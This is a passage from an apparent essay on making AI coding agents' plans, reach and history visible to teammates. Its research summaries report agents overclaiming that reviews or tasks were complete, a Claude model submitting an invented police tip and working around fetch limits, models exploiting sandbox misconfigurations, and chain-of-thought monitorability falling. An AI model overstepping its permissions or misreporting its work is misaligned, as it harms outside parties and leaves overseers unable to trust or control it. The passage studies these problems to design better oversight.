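Scheduled runs make the strongest case for a new element. If Ines has set an agent to update the app's outdated libraries every Monday at 02:00, a teammate who sees the schedule on Friday knows which agent will run, when it will start and what instruction it will get. They can finish a risky change first, or ask Ines to skip a week. A calendar of upcoming runs would show all this and leave teammates little to infer. It would be reasonable to add an element for upcoming runs, with the question "What is due to run, and when?"

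The schedule is much less informative about what the agent will do once it starts. That depends on which libraries are out of date on Monday and how the agent responds if an update breaks the tests. Broader instructions, such as "keep the app secure", can change in meaning over the months. The run may also not happen if a password has expired or the machine is off.

A plan is more detailed than a schedule but less binding. The agent may revise it, often for good reason. If Ines's agent discovers that the dates come from a library shared with another app, it should change its plan, but anyone who read the first version is then misinformed. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, judges the agent against its first plan until the first revision, and against the new plan after that. A display could likewise show the current version with the time of the last change.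 This would help less if the plan is vague. "Update the date tests" could mean correcting a faulty test or overwriting its expected output so that it passes.

The agent may also ignore the plan. In an ordinary harness, the plan is just text in the history that the model receives, and nothing forces the next tool call to match it.

### How often agents keep to a plan

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models choose an approach and write a plan for each task, then gave the plan to an ordinary agent loop running on the same model. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between. On software bugs, 12% to 25% of runs passed, depending on the model. The highest pass rates, 42% to 68%, came from one of two sets of web-browsing tasks. Agents followed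 long plans much less often. On the other set of web tasks, the model Qwen3.6 kept to 31.5% of plans with four or five steps and 4.2% of those with more than ten.

This test is strict, since one skipped step fails the whole plan, and the measurement is rough. When two people independently judged 100 of the runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program agreed with each of them about as well. People can therefore disagree about whether an agent did what it had planned even with a complete record in front of them, and a teammate watching live is unlikely to do better.

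Liu and colleagues used a more forgiving measure on 21,120 runs with four models. Their score is the geometric mean of the share of planned phases that occur, the share that occur in the right order, and a third number that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds and patches a bug without reproducing it or validating the patch gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.63.

The researchers wrote the plan, so the study tests whether agents follow instructions more than whether they stick to their own plans. The departures were often sensible. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. Devstral-small wrote the reproduction test before the patch even when the instructions reversed that order. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, and made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more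 closely. Liu and colleagues suspect that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it.

A harness can also enforce a plan by handing the agent one step at a time. Oota and colleagues built versions that did this, so the order of work matched the plan by design. Even so, in simulated household tasks, agents working through plans with nested subgoals completed every step before their budget ran out in only 30% to 41% of cases. In the same tasks, the correlation between a plan's judged quality and the outcome never exceeded 0.18, so someone who approves a plan learns what the agent is meant to do but very little about whether it will succeed.

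### What written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is text they generate before an answer or a tool call. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what actually drove the behaviour, and monitorable if a reader, usually another model, can detect some property of the behaviour from it. The text can look like a direct view of the agent's intentions, but it may not be faithful. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is not a faithful explanation.

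The usual test of faithfulness plants a hint. In the version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), it goes like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, for example with B.
2. The researchers ask again, adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to D, since the hint presumably caused the switch.
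4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so searching for a mention can mislead. That is a fair point about faithfulness, but a teammate still needs to know what influenced the agent. If an outdated code comment persuaded the agent to change its approach, reasoning that omits the comment won't tell the teammate why the approach changed.

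Quiz questions also don't represent agent work well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. This is somewhat reassuring when an agent is fixing a difficult bug, but less so when it is making a routine edit that it could make without writing out its reasoning first.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some changed the input and tested whether a monitor could find evidence that the change had influenced the model. Others tested whether the monitor could identify the steps the model had taken on problems with only a few possible solutions, or predict something measurable, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the model's reasoning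 than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". The reasoning that models wrote before replying helped monitors more than the replies did. Asking an agent why it did something is therefore probably a weaker check for a teammate than reading what it wrote at the time, if the harness makes that text available.

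Newer models can be harder to monitor than earlier ones. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI says its evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it instructed them to do so. Even so, a team that relies on an agent's written reasoning to see what the agent intends could learn less from it after an upgrade, although the interface would look the same.

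### When "done" is wrong

A report that work is finished is partly about the future, because it implies that the agent will do nothing more and that other people can build on the result. If the report is false, teammates stop waiting for work they still need.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five review tasks, such as checking whether a payments service was ready to release. All the files for a task fitted in the model's context window. A program used the tool results to establish which files the agent had seen, counting a file as seen if even one line unique to it had appeared. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents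 that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had seen every file.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates should not be applied to ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used a more natural sample in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents with the records of the work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

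They also studied 339 claims from cases where a user challenged a report and the agent admitted a problem. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded it to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. Most of the report was true, which is why such errors are hard to spot. Resolving a disputed report took a median of three more user turns, though some cases took far longer.

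When agents misreport their work, they mostly overstate how much they finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, all nine reports that the record failed to support claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a team can usually trust an agent's report of incomplete work and should check its claims of completion.

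Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the session's records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. For a review like those in Smyth and colleagues' study, the harness could just print "31 of 40 files opened" beside the agent's summary.

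### Reasons and forecasts in the agent transparency model

Intention is one of many elements in Gutwin and Greenberg's framework, but research on military robots gives prediction a larger place. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's levels of perceiving, understanding and predicting into three levels of information that an agent's display should provide.

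| Level | What the display provides | For Ines's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current goals, plans and actions | "Changing the date format in `src/dates.ts`" |
| 2 | The reasoning behind them, including constraints | "17 files use this function, so one edit covers them all" |
| 3 | Expected outcomes and uncertainty | "Two tests will probably fail; exported spreadsheets may change too" |

The intention element fits almost entirely within level 1 of the model. The model adds the reasons for an action and a forecast of its consequences. The forecast is more useful to teammates than the reasons, since the person who maintains the spreadsheets may not care which function the agent edits but would want to know that the exports might change.

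Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed simulated unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Everyone completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In each set of eight, the agent's recommendation was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the display provided more levels, and their workload and response times did not increase.

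The result supports showing more than the current action, but each display kept the previous one's information and added more, so the experiment can't show what forecasts would achieve without reasons. Participants were also there to evaluate recommendations, whereas a teammate has other work to do. The model also assumes that the reasons and forecasts are worth reading. A language model writes its own reasons and forecasts, so the evidence on hints and false completion reports applies to them too.

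### Behaviour that others can rely on and change

Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2014) developed *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work closely with people. It starts from how partners depend on each other and sets three requirements. Observability means that each partner shows the others the relevant parts of its status and of its knowledge of the team, task and surroundings. Predictability means that a partner's actions are regular enough for the others to rely on when planning their own. Directability means that partners can influence each other's actions.

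Observability largely overlaps with the awareness elements. Predictability differs from both intention and level 3 of the transparency model because it is a property of the agent's behaviour. If an agent follows its plan in only a quarter of its runs, displaying the plan more clearly will only make people more confident in a poor forecast. The designer has to change the agent, for example by having the harness enforce the order of steps or block edits to any file the agent has not first claimed. This makes the agent less flexible, and the agents in Liu and colleagues' study sometimes had good reasons to depart from their instructions. As a compromise, the designer could let the agent change its plan freely but have the harness publish the new version before the next edit.

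Directability lets people change an action they predict. The person watching a hand move towards the scissors can say "wait, I need those". A teammate who learns on Friday about Monday's library update may have no way to pause it, because only Ines can change the schedule. They can still plan around the update, but the calendar entry would be more useful if it had a button to postpone the run or, failing that, Ines's name.

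## Where: location, gaze, view and reach

A teammate who sees Monday's library update on the calendar will want to know whether it will overlap with their own work. If everyone were working around a table, they could look and see. Gutwin and Greenberg's four "where" elements (location, gaze, view and reach) assume a flat surface on which everyone has a position. Each person is in one place, two hands close together may collide, and how far someone can see or reach depends on where they are standing.

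A repository has no surface like a table's, and the distance between two files in its folders is a poor guide to whether work on one will disturb the other. Ines's agent edited only `src/dates.ts`, but the function it was changing appears in 17 files. Someone working on the spreadsheet exports, in a distant folder, could find their tests failing.

The four elements remain useful if each has an equivalent that software can detect.

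| Element | At a table | For an agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the person is working | The file, branch, record, host or web page it is acting on | An agent can act in several places at once |
| Gaze | Where the person is looking | What it has just read or queried | Reading something doesn't show that the agent used it |
| View | What the person can see from there | The text in its context window | The harness can shorten the text without anyone noticing |
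| Reach | The area the person can change | What its tools, credentials and network access let it change | People can't see it, and settings files show only part of it |

### Several locations at once

While Ines's agent edits `src/dates.ts`, its location is that file. A code editor could mark the file for everyone on the team, similar to how a floating figure marked the agent's place on the Figma canvas.

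But the team may have a dozen copies of `src/dates.ts`. The agent could be editing one on its own branch, a separate line of changes that developers can later merge into the main version. If a teammate is editing the same file on another branch, their changes can't collide with the agent's yet, but they may conflict when somebody merges the branches. A display that showed only the file name would therefore raise a false alarm now, while one that showed only the branch would hide the later conflict.

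Some agents create branches with recognisable names. When Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025, they got about 2.1 million matches for branches starting with `codex/`, 338,000 for `copilot/` and 20,700 for `claude/`. They also got 2.7 million matches for commits containing an Anthropic address. Even if each `claude/` branch had dozens of commits, most of Claude Code's work was probably on branches with ordinary names. That would make sense because Claude Code often runs in a developer's own terminal, on whatever branch the developer has open.

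A single command can also put an agent in many places. The Prettier command changed 26 files with one tool call. If Ines is running two more sessions, and each has started sub-agents, the question "where is the agent?" has no single answer. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59% said the same of reviewing code they had not written.

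Gutwin and Greenberg advise designers to give more specific information to people who work together more closely, and to update the display more often when the information changes more often. A colleague editing the same function needs to know which lines the agent is changing, while someone on another team may need only the name of the repository. But an agent can change location every few seconds, and few people could follow a marker that moved that fast. Showing all the places the agent has changed in the past ten minutes would usually be more useful than showing its current position.

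### What the agent has read

In one respect, an agent's gaze is easier to detect than a person's, because the agent's reads and queries already pass through the harness and no eye tracking is needed.

However, an agent that requests a page may not get to read it. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of small, informal tests of Claude Code, in which Claude usually had not read the page itself. Claude Code first checks the site's name against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains, and it refused Reddit, the BBC and The Economist before sending them any request. Some sites block Claude themselves. CNN, for example, refused Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request. Other sites try to keep out anything that isn't a real browser, and Booking.com's page came back blank. Most of the failures happened before Claude saw a page at all, although Saxton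 had expected the main problem to be a later step that summarises the page.

These tests covered only one tool, and the list of refusals will soon be out of date because sites change their rules. But the tests show why a display of gaze should be based on what the agent receives rather than what it requests. Otherwise, it may show "Reading bbc.co.uk" when the agent never received the page. Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria for the blocklist, so Ines can't easily predict which sites her agent will be unable to read.

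An agent may read something without using it. The search for `formatDate` returned 41 lines, and the agent may have relied on only one. A person who studies a plan for a minute is probably thinking about it, because looking takes time, but an agent can read a 212-line file to find a single line. Its written reasoning may not show what it used, since models often fail to mention hints that influenced them.

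The record is better evidence of what an agent has not read. If Ines's agent never opened the export code, it can't have checked that code by reading it, even if its closing message implies that it did. The colleague who maintains the exports might find "not opened: `src/export`" more useful than a long list of opened files. To be reliable, the display would also have to track files that shell commands printed and files that sub-agents read.

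### A view that can shrink

An agent's closest equivalent to a person's view is the text in its context window, because the model can use that text without another tool call. Whatever the agent reads stays in the window at first, so its view grows as it works, whereas a person's view changes whenever they turn their head.

The text in the context window is a snapshot, which can go out of date. Suppose the agent reads `src/dates.ts` at 10:00 and Ines corrects a line in the same copy of the file at 10:05. Two people at a table would both see the correction. The agent still has the old line in its context and may base its next edit on that line unless it rereads the file or the harness notifies it of the change. So Ines can't assume the agent knows about her correction just because it has read the file.

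The view can also shrink. Suppose Ines starts by telling the agent to leave the spreadsheet exports alone, then assures the colleague who maintains them that they are safe. Over the next two hours, search results and test output fill the context window. The harness replaces the older part with a summary that describes the date change in detail but omits the instruction about the exports. The agent may then reasonably decide that finishing the job includes changing them. Writing the summary changes no files, so the colleague gets no warning through feedthrough, and Ines may have left her terminal by then.

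In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 25% of developers reported losing progress after unexpected context resets, and 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. The answers suggest that changes to an agent's context surprise people, but they don't show how often an agent lost an important instruction.

Ines could use a meter showing how full the context window is to see that a summary is coming, but not what it will leave out. She would learn more from a list of the instructions still in the context, updated after every summary. The list would show which instructions the model can draw on, but not whether it will follow them.

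"Where can they see?" also has a second answer for an agent, because it can open any file its permissions allow. Someone who wonders whether the agent has taken their comment into account needs to know what is in its context window, while someone who wants to keep a document private needs to know what the agent could open. The person whose unfinished poster Team Agent shared would have needed to know the latter. At a table, people can see whatever is in front of them, so a single element covers both.

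### Why reach matters more for agents

People at a table can reach about an arm's length, and everyone can see that. Human reach in software has never been so obvious. For example, Ines may have been able to delete the whole repository for years without most of her colleagues knowing.

Ines's job gives her colleagues a fair idea of what she is likely to change, and she knows unwritten rules, such as leaving other teams' tickets alone. They can't rely on either with an agent. Two sessions of the same product can have very different powers, depending on their settings and the accounts they use, and the agent may not follow an unwritten rule unless its instructions include it. It can also use far more of its reach in an afternoon than Ines would.

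For an agent to change something, the harness has to offer a suitable tool and the permission settings have to let it run. If the object is on another system, the network must also allow the connection, and that system must accept the agent's credentials or need none. The agent can reach anything that at least one open route leads to. A limit often blocks only one route, so even the strictest limit may not set the edge of the agent's reach. For example, if the settings forbid the web tool, a shell command may still be able to download a page. Ines's terminal may have many open routes, because the agent can use her keys and act under her name.

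### What a permission file shows

Teams often store part of this information in the repository. Robbes and colleagues point out that some configuration files list an agent's permissions. For example, a file may allow the agent to read files freely, require a developer's approval before it writes them, and forbid it to access the internet. The files may also list MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent more tools, such as access to a ticket tracker.

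A file of this kind for Ines's project might contain these rules:

| Rule | What a teammate can learn | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Allow reading and searching files | The agent may have read anything in the project | Whether it can also read Ines's other folders |
| Ask before editing files | Ines had a chance to see each edit | Whether she looked closely |
| Allow commands starting with `npx jest` | The agent can run tests whenever it likes | What the tests can change |
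| Ask before other shell commands | The agent needs approval to install or upload anything from the terminal | Whether Ines has since approved some commands permanently |
| Forbid the web tool | The team doesn't want the agent to use the internet | Whether a permitted command can still connect to it |
| Connect the ticket tracker's MCP server | The agent can use the tracker | Which account it uses, and whether that account can change tickets or only read them |

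A designer who reads this file learns that the agent may be able to change tickets, which they might not have guessed from a request to fix dates. They also learn that they can ask Ines about unexpected edits, since she had to approve them.

But the third rule weakens the second. The command `npx jest dates -u` starts with the permitted words and overwrites saved test output, so the agent can change those files without asking. Tests are also programs, and once Ines approves an edit to a test, the agent can run it without asking again. Unless something else blocks the network, that test could contact a website even though the web tool is off. It is sensible to let an agent run tests and to forbid it to browse, but the gap is easy to miss unless someone considers the two rules together.

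The file may not contain the whole configuration either. Ines could have other settings on her laptop, and Robbes and colleagues note that some developers keep agent settings in separate repositories. Formats also differ between products, and 74% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey used at least three agents. To find out what all of a developer's agents could change, a teammate might have to learn several formats.

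Only 53% of the developers Wu and colleagues studied said they restricted their agents' access, although 64% were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions. The researchers also found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with more safeguards.

A permission file is therefore better evidence of what a team wants to allow than of what an agent can do. To check what the agent can do, software could start a session with the same settings and accounts and try a few harmless actions, such as writing a temporary file outside the project, contacting a test website or commenting on a dummy ticket. The designer would also find the results easier to understand than the rules.

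### The false police tip

In 2026, Anthropic found that its agents had acted on outside systems in ways it had not intended. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude used the form to submit an invented tip about someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

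Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms in general.

The police later found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after the discovery. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

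A list of the accounts that Claude could use would not have revealed this risk, because police accept tips from anybody and any agent that can submit web forms can send one. The police did have feedthrough, a new record, but it read like a message from a member of the public. Anthropic had the log that identified the real author, but somebody still had to look for the incident there. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company began reviewing transcripts in July but first concentrated on cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. Only later did it include tests that gave Claude internet access on purpose.

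Under the rule against destructive submissions, Claude had to judge what counted as destructive. The harness could instead have paused before every submission to an outside site and shown a person the destination and the text. In an automated test on random pages, that might have meant many prompts, and people might have stopped reading them. A daily list of the organisations that had received something from an agent would have been less work to check. It would not have stopped the tip, but someone might have noticed a police department on the list in July.

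Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories: submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete the task as given.

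An agent's reach also differs from a person's reach across a table because it depends partly on how hard the agent looks for another route. Even an accurate list of the agent's permissions can therefore understate what it can change.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified each government agency involved. Rijo points out that the company didn't say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed, so readers can't tell how common such actions are. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

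### When isolation can replace a display

Gutwin and Greenberg remark that people who always work in fixed areas need no display of location. An agent with no internet access is an extreme case, since nobody needs to ask which websites it is changing. Teams can give an agent a fixed area by putting it on its own branch or in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network connections it can use.

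A branch often works well for code. Ines's agent could rewrite all 312 files in `src` on its own branch without disturbing anyone, and the pull request would show teammates the result before it affected them. They wouldn't need to know which file the agent was editing.

But a branch separates only the files in the repository. If the agent also has access to the ticket tracker, its changes there affect everyone immediately. Separate branches can also hide duplicated work, as when two agents fix the same bug overnight. And two changes can merge without a text conflict and still break the app. One branch might change the format that `formatDate` produces, while another adds a screen that relies on the old format. A one-line notice that Ines's agent is changing the date format could prevent both problems, so teammates still need to know roughly what is happening on a branch, even if they don't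 need the agent's exact location.

A sandbox can restrict an agent much more than a branch can. Robbes and colleagues mention that containers, a common way to build a sandbox, make full autonomy less risky because they control what the agent can affect. This protection depends on the boundary being where people think it is.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to the tests' instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One outside partner had built all four tests.

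Anthropic was wrong about what these agents could reach, as any team relying on the word "sandbox" would have been, and it also had trouble working out afterwards which tests had been online. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The scan missed another set of runs with access, which Anthropic noticed in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The fourth incident, from January, was in that set. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the search. It found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

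Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* suggests that configuring a sandbox correctly is harder than building one that models don't break out of. The company reviewed recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to. It did find that models had made use of various misconfigurations, though none of these compromised outside systems.

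Isolation can therefore replace a location display if the agent can change only what is inside its area and its results leave through a step that people see, such as a pull request. Reformatting code in a container with no network connection and no accounts would qualify. The date task would not, as long as the agent could change tickets. Teammates would also want to know about that task because their code depends on the date format.

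Isolation also makes the boundary more important to watch than the agent's position. The boundary is easier to watch too, because it should hardly change, while the position can change every few seconds. By Gutwin and Greenberg's rule about frequency, a display of the boundary could stay the same for weeks, provided that it showed any change at once. Anthropic has built a similar monitor for its tests, a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An organisation outside the boundary, such as a police department, would still depend on that person to tell it about anything the classifier missed.

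## When and how: the history of agent work

The agent runs Ines's library update at two on Monday morning, when nobody is there to see what it changes or which files it reads. By nine, when the colleague who maintains the spreadsheet exports starts work, the agent has stopped. It has no current action or location to display, and the colleague needs to know what happened overnight.

Gutwin and Greenberg list elements of awareness that concern the past but say little about them. They were describing people who work at the same time, and two people who sort slides together all afternoon see most of the changes as they happen. An agent working in the background can start and finish a whole task between the times a teammate looks at the workspace. The teammate can then learn about the task only from its history.

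### Coming back to a changed workspace

In *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, Tam and Greenberg (2006) extended the original framework, published four years earlier, to people who have been away for hours, days or weeks. They define change awareness as the ability to track the changes that others make to a shared document or workspace at different times.

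One of their examples comes from Canmore, a small Canadian town where developers and town administrators negotiated housing plans by sending drawings back and forth. In one version, the developers added a gate across the main entrance. The administrators approved the plan without noticing the gate, a small mark on a complex drawing with many other changes. They discovered it after the developers had built it, and the dispute reached the front page of the local newspaper. The developers said they had told a member of staff about the gate.

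People returning to a workspace first want to know whether anything has changed since they last looked. Tam and Greenberg argue that software should let them find this out with very little effort. People then look for details, which Tam and Greenberg's framework groups under six questions.

| Question | Elements | What the exports colleague might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Where? | Location, gaze and edit history | Which folders did the agent change, and which did it only read? |
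| Who? | Presence, readership and authorship history; identity | Whose agent was it, and has anyone looked at the result? |
| What? | Action history | What did it do to the export code? |
| How? | Process and outcome history | What steps did it take, and how does the code differ from Friday's? |
| When? | Event history | Did the update run before or after my last change? |
| Why? | Cognitive and motivational history | Why did it replace that library? |

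The new question, "why", covers both cognitive history, the reasoning behind a change, and motivational history, the impulse that led to it. The second is included because people sometimes act on the spur of the moment. Tam and Greenberg thought that computers could not work out such reasons and expected the people making changes to write them down. A language model can now write a reason for every change, but the reason may leave out what actually influenced the agent.

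The framework also divides "how" into process history, which contains the steps that led to a result, and outcome history, which contains only the differences between the start and the end. A graphic artist who wants to learn a visual effect needs the steps, while a newspaper editor checking a reporter's article has no time for the rough drafts and needs only the outcome.

People can ask all six questions about an artifact, a person or a whole workspace. The exports colleague starts from a file, Ines might start from her agent, and someone back from holiday might start from the repository. When Tam and Greenberg applied the framework to PastDraw, a drawing program they had built earlier, they found that the program mostly showed what had happened to individual objects and was much less help to someone who wanted to know what a colleague had been trying to achieve overall. This exercise shows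 how to use the framework, but it doesn't test whether the list of questions is complete or leads to better software.

### The record behind each element

An agent's work usually leaves more records than a person's, but the records are kept in different places, and who can open them depends on the record. The table lists the usual records for a team that uses GitHub.

| Element | Usual record | Who can open it | How long it lasts | What it misses |
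|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact history | Version history in Git | Anyone with access to the repository | As long as the repository, unless someone rewrites it | States between commits, and objects outside the repository |
| Action history | Session log | From the initiator alone to anyone with access to the repository | From 30 days to the life of the account | Discussion and work outside the session |
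| Event history | Commit times and the audit log | Audit log: enterprise owners and people with a special role | Audit log: 180 days | Audit log: prompts in local sessions |
| Presence history | List of agent runs | Cloud runs: anyone with access to the repository | Cloud runs: users can't delete them | Local runs that nobody has shared |
| Location history | Access logs, and file paths in session logs | Usually administrators or the initiator | Depends on the system | Often, files that shell commands read |

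Version history is the easiest of these to use, because Git can show exactly how any two commits differ. But commits can be too far apart to capture work with an AI. For *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers about programming with AI assistants. One tried to commit after every change the AI made, but found this annoying and often forgot. Another sometimes had to discard working code along with a mistake, because the last commit came before both.

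Some harnesses save versions more often. Claude Code stores the state of files at certain points so that a user can go back. Pearce points out in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* that this covers only files that Claude changed with its file-editing tools. In Ines's date task, going back would restore `src/dates.ts` but not the overwritten test output or the other files that Prettier reformatted, because the agent changed those through shell commands.

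The session log covers both senses of action history, showing how one operation happened and what the agent has been doing. Access depends largely on where the agent ran. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to a repository can see the sessions of Copilot's cloud agent there. Sessions on a developer's own machine are private unless the developer shares them, and people who receive a shared session can only view it.

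Retention periods vary just as much. According to *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, GitHub keeps the cloud agent's session logs for the life of the account. Claude Code stores transcripts on the user's machine and deletes them after 30 days by default (Anthropic, *Data usage*). The developer Willison (2025) called this automatic deletion "nasty" and published a setting that postpones it for 274 years. A team that uses both products could therefore lose the log of a major local task after a month while still having logs of trivial cloud tasks years later.

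Keeping everything is risky because a log can contain passwords or private remarks. VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history* warns that the filter may miss some secrets before the editor uploads a session. People can archive Copilot's cloud sessions but not delete them, and Cursor's *Retention of cloud agent sessions* describes the same restriction for Cursor's cloud agents.

For event history, the time on a commit shows when the agent saved its changes, which may be an hour after it made the first one. GitHub's audit log is more detailed for actions on the website, such as opening a pull request. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists fields for the session that produced an event and the person who initiated it. But ordinary teammates can't open this log, and it doesn't include the prompts that people send from their own machines. In 2024, it also kept Git events for only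 seven days, according to GitHub's *Viewing the audit logs for organizations in your enterprise account*.

Some large customers can now fill part of this gap. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feature that sends prompts, responses and tool calls from all Copilot clients, including local ones, to a company's own logging system. Enterprise owners can also request the last 48 hours of data. These records help an investigator more than a colleague who wants to know what happened to the exports. A session Ines has not shared with her teammates may still reach her employer's logs.

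Run records are the best source for presence history. GitHub lets administrators filter sessions by repository, initiator and status, with separate labels for sessions that have completed, failed, timed out or stopped to wait for a user. The labels are useful because a finished job and one that has been waiting hours for an answer look the same in the repository. Claude Code also tracks presence on a developer's machine. According to Anthropic, it keeps a small file for each running session and removes it when the session exits, so these files provide no history.

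Location history has the weakest records, because an agent can read a file without changing it. VS Code's local history stores file paths from tool calls, including calls that read files, but a file that the agent printed with a shell command may not appear. Other systems, such as ticket trackers, keep access logs, but teammates usually can't open them.

A record of who has read a file is also weaker evidence of acceptance when the readers include agents. Tam and Greenberg wanted software to keep readership history partly because a colleague who has seen a change and not objected has, in effect, accepted it. An agent that opened the same file may only have been looking for a function name. If a display shows "viewed by six" and four are agents, people could easily mistake the agents' silence for approval.

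### From a changed line to the session log

Suppose that Ines had given the date task to Copilot's cloud agent. A few weeks later, the exports colleague finds a line of code that puts the day before the month in spreadsheets, and wants to know why. They can trace it as follows:

1. They ask Git which commit last changed the line.
2. They open that commit, which lists Copilot as the author and Ines as the co-author.
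3. At the end of the commit message, they find a trailer called `Agent-Logs-Url`, which GitHub introduced in March 2026. It contains a permanent link.
4. They follow the link to the session log, which shows the agent's written reasoning and the tools it used to understand the code, change it and check the result.
5. They search the log for the export file and read the steps around it.

The commit message might be only "Update date format". In the log, the colleague might find Ines's request to change the format "wherever the app displays a date", followed by the agent's remark that exported spreadsheets display dates too. The colleague would then know that the agent interpreted the request broadly and that Ines may never have thought about spreadsheets. Without the log, the colleague would have to ask Ines, who might not remember or might never have known.

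This chain can break at several points. If Prettier later reformatted the line, Git shows the reformatting commit first, and the colleague has to look further back in the history. After a squash merge, the link survives only if the new commit's message includes it. GitHub's announcement doesn't cover this case. The colleague may still find the session through the pull request, if they can tell which one the commit came from.

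A local session may never have had a link. If Ines ran Claude Code in her terminal, the log is on her laptop, and Claude Code deletes it after 30 days by default. She could share the log of a local Copilot session, but only if the colleague knows about the session and asks for it. Local sessions are also the most likely to have produced commits under her name alone, so the colleague may have no reason to ask.

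Even an intact link works only for people with permission to open it. A support worker who hears about the spreadsheets from a customer may not have access to the repository. If another team copies the code and its history, including the link, into its own repository, members of that team may not be able to open the log.

### A record that nobody reads

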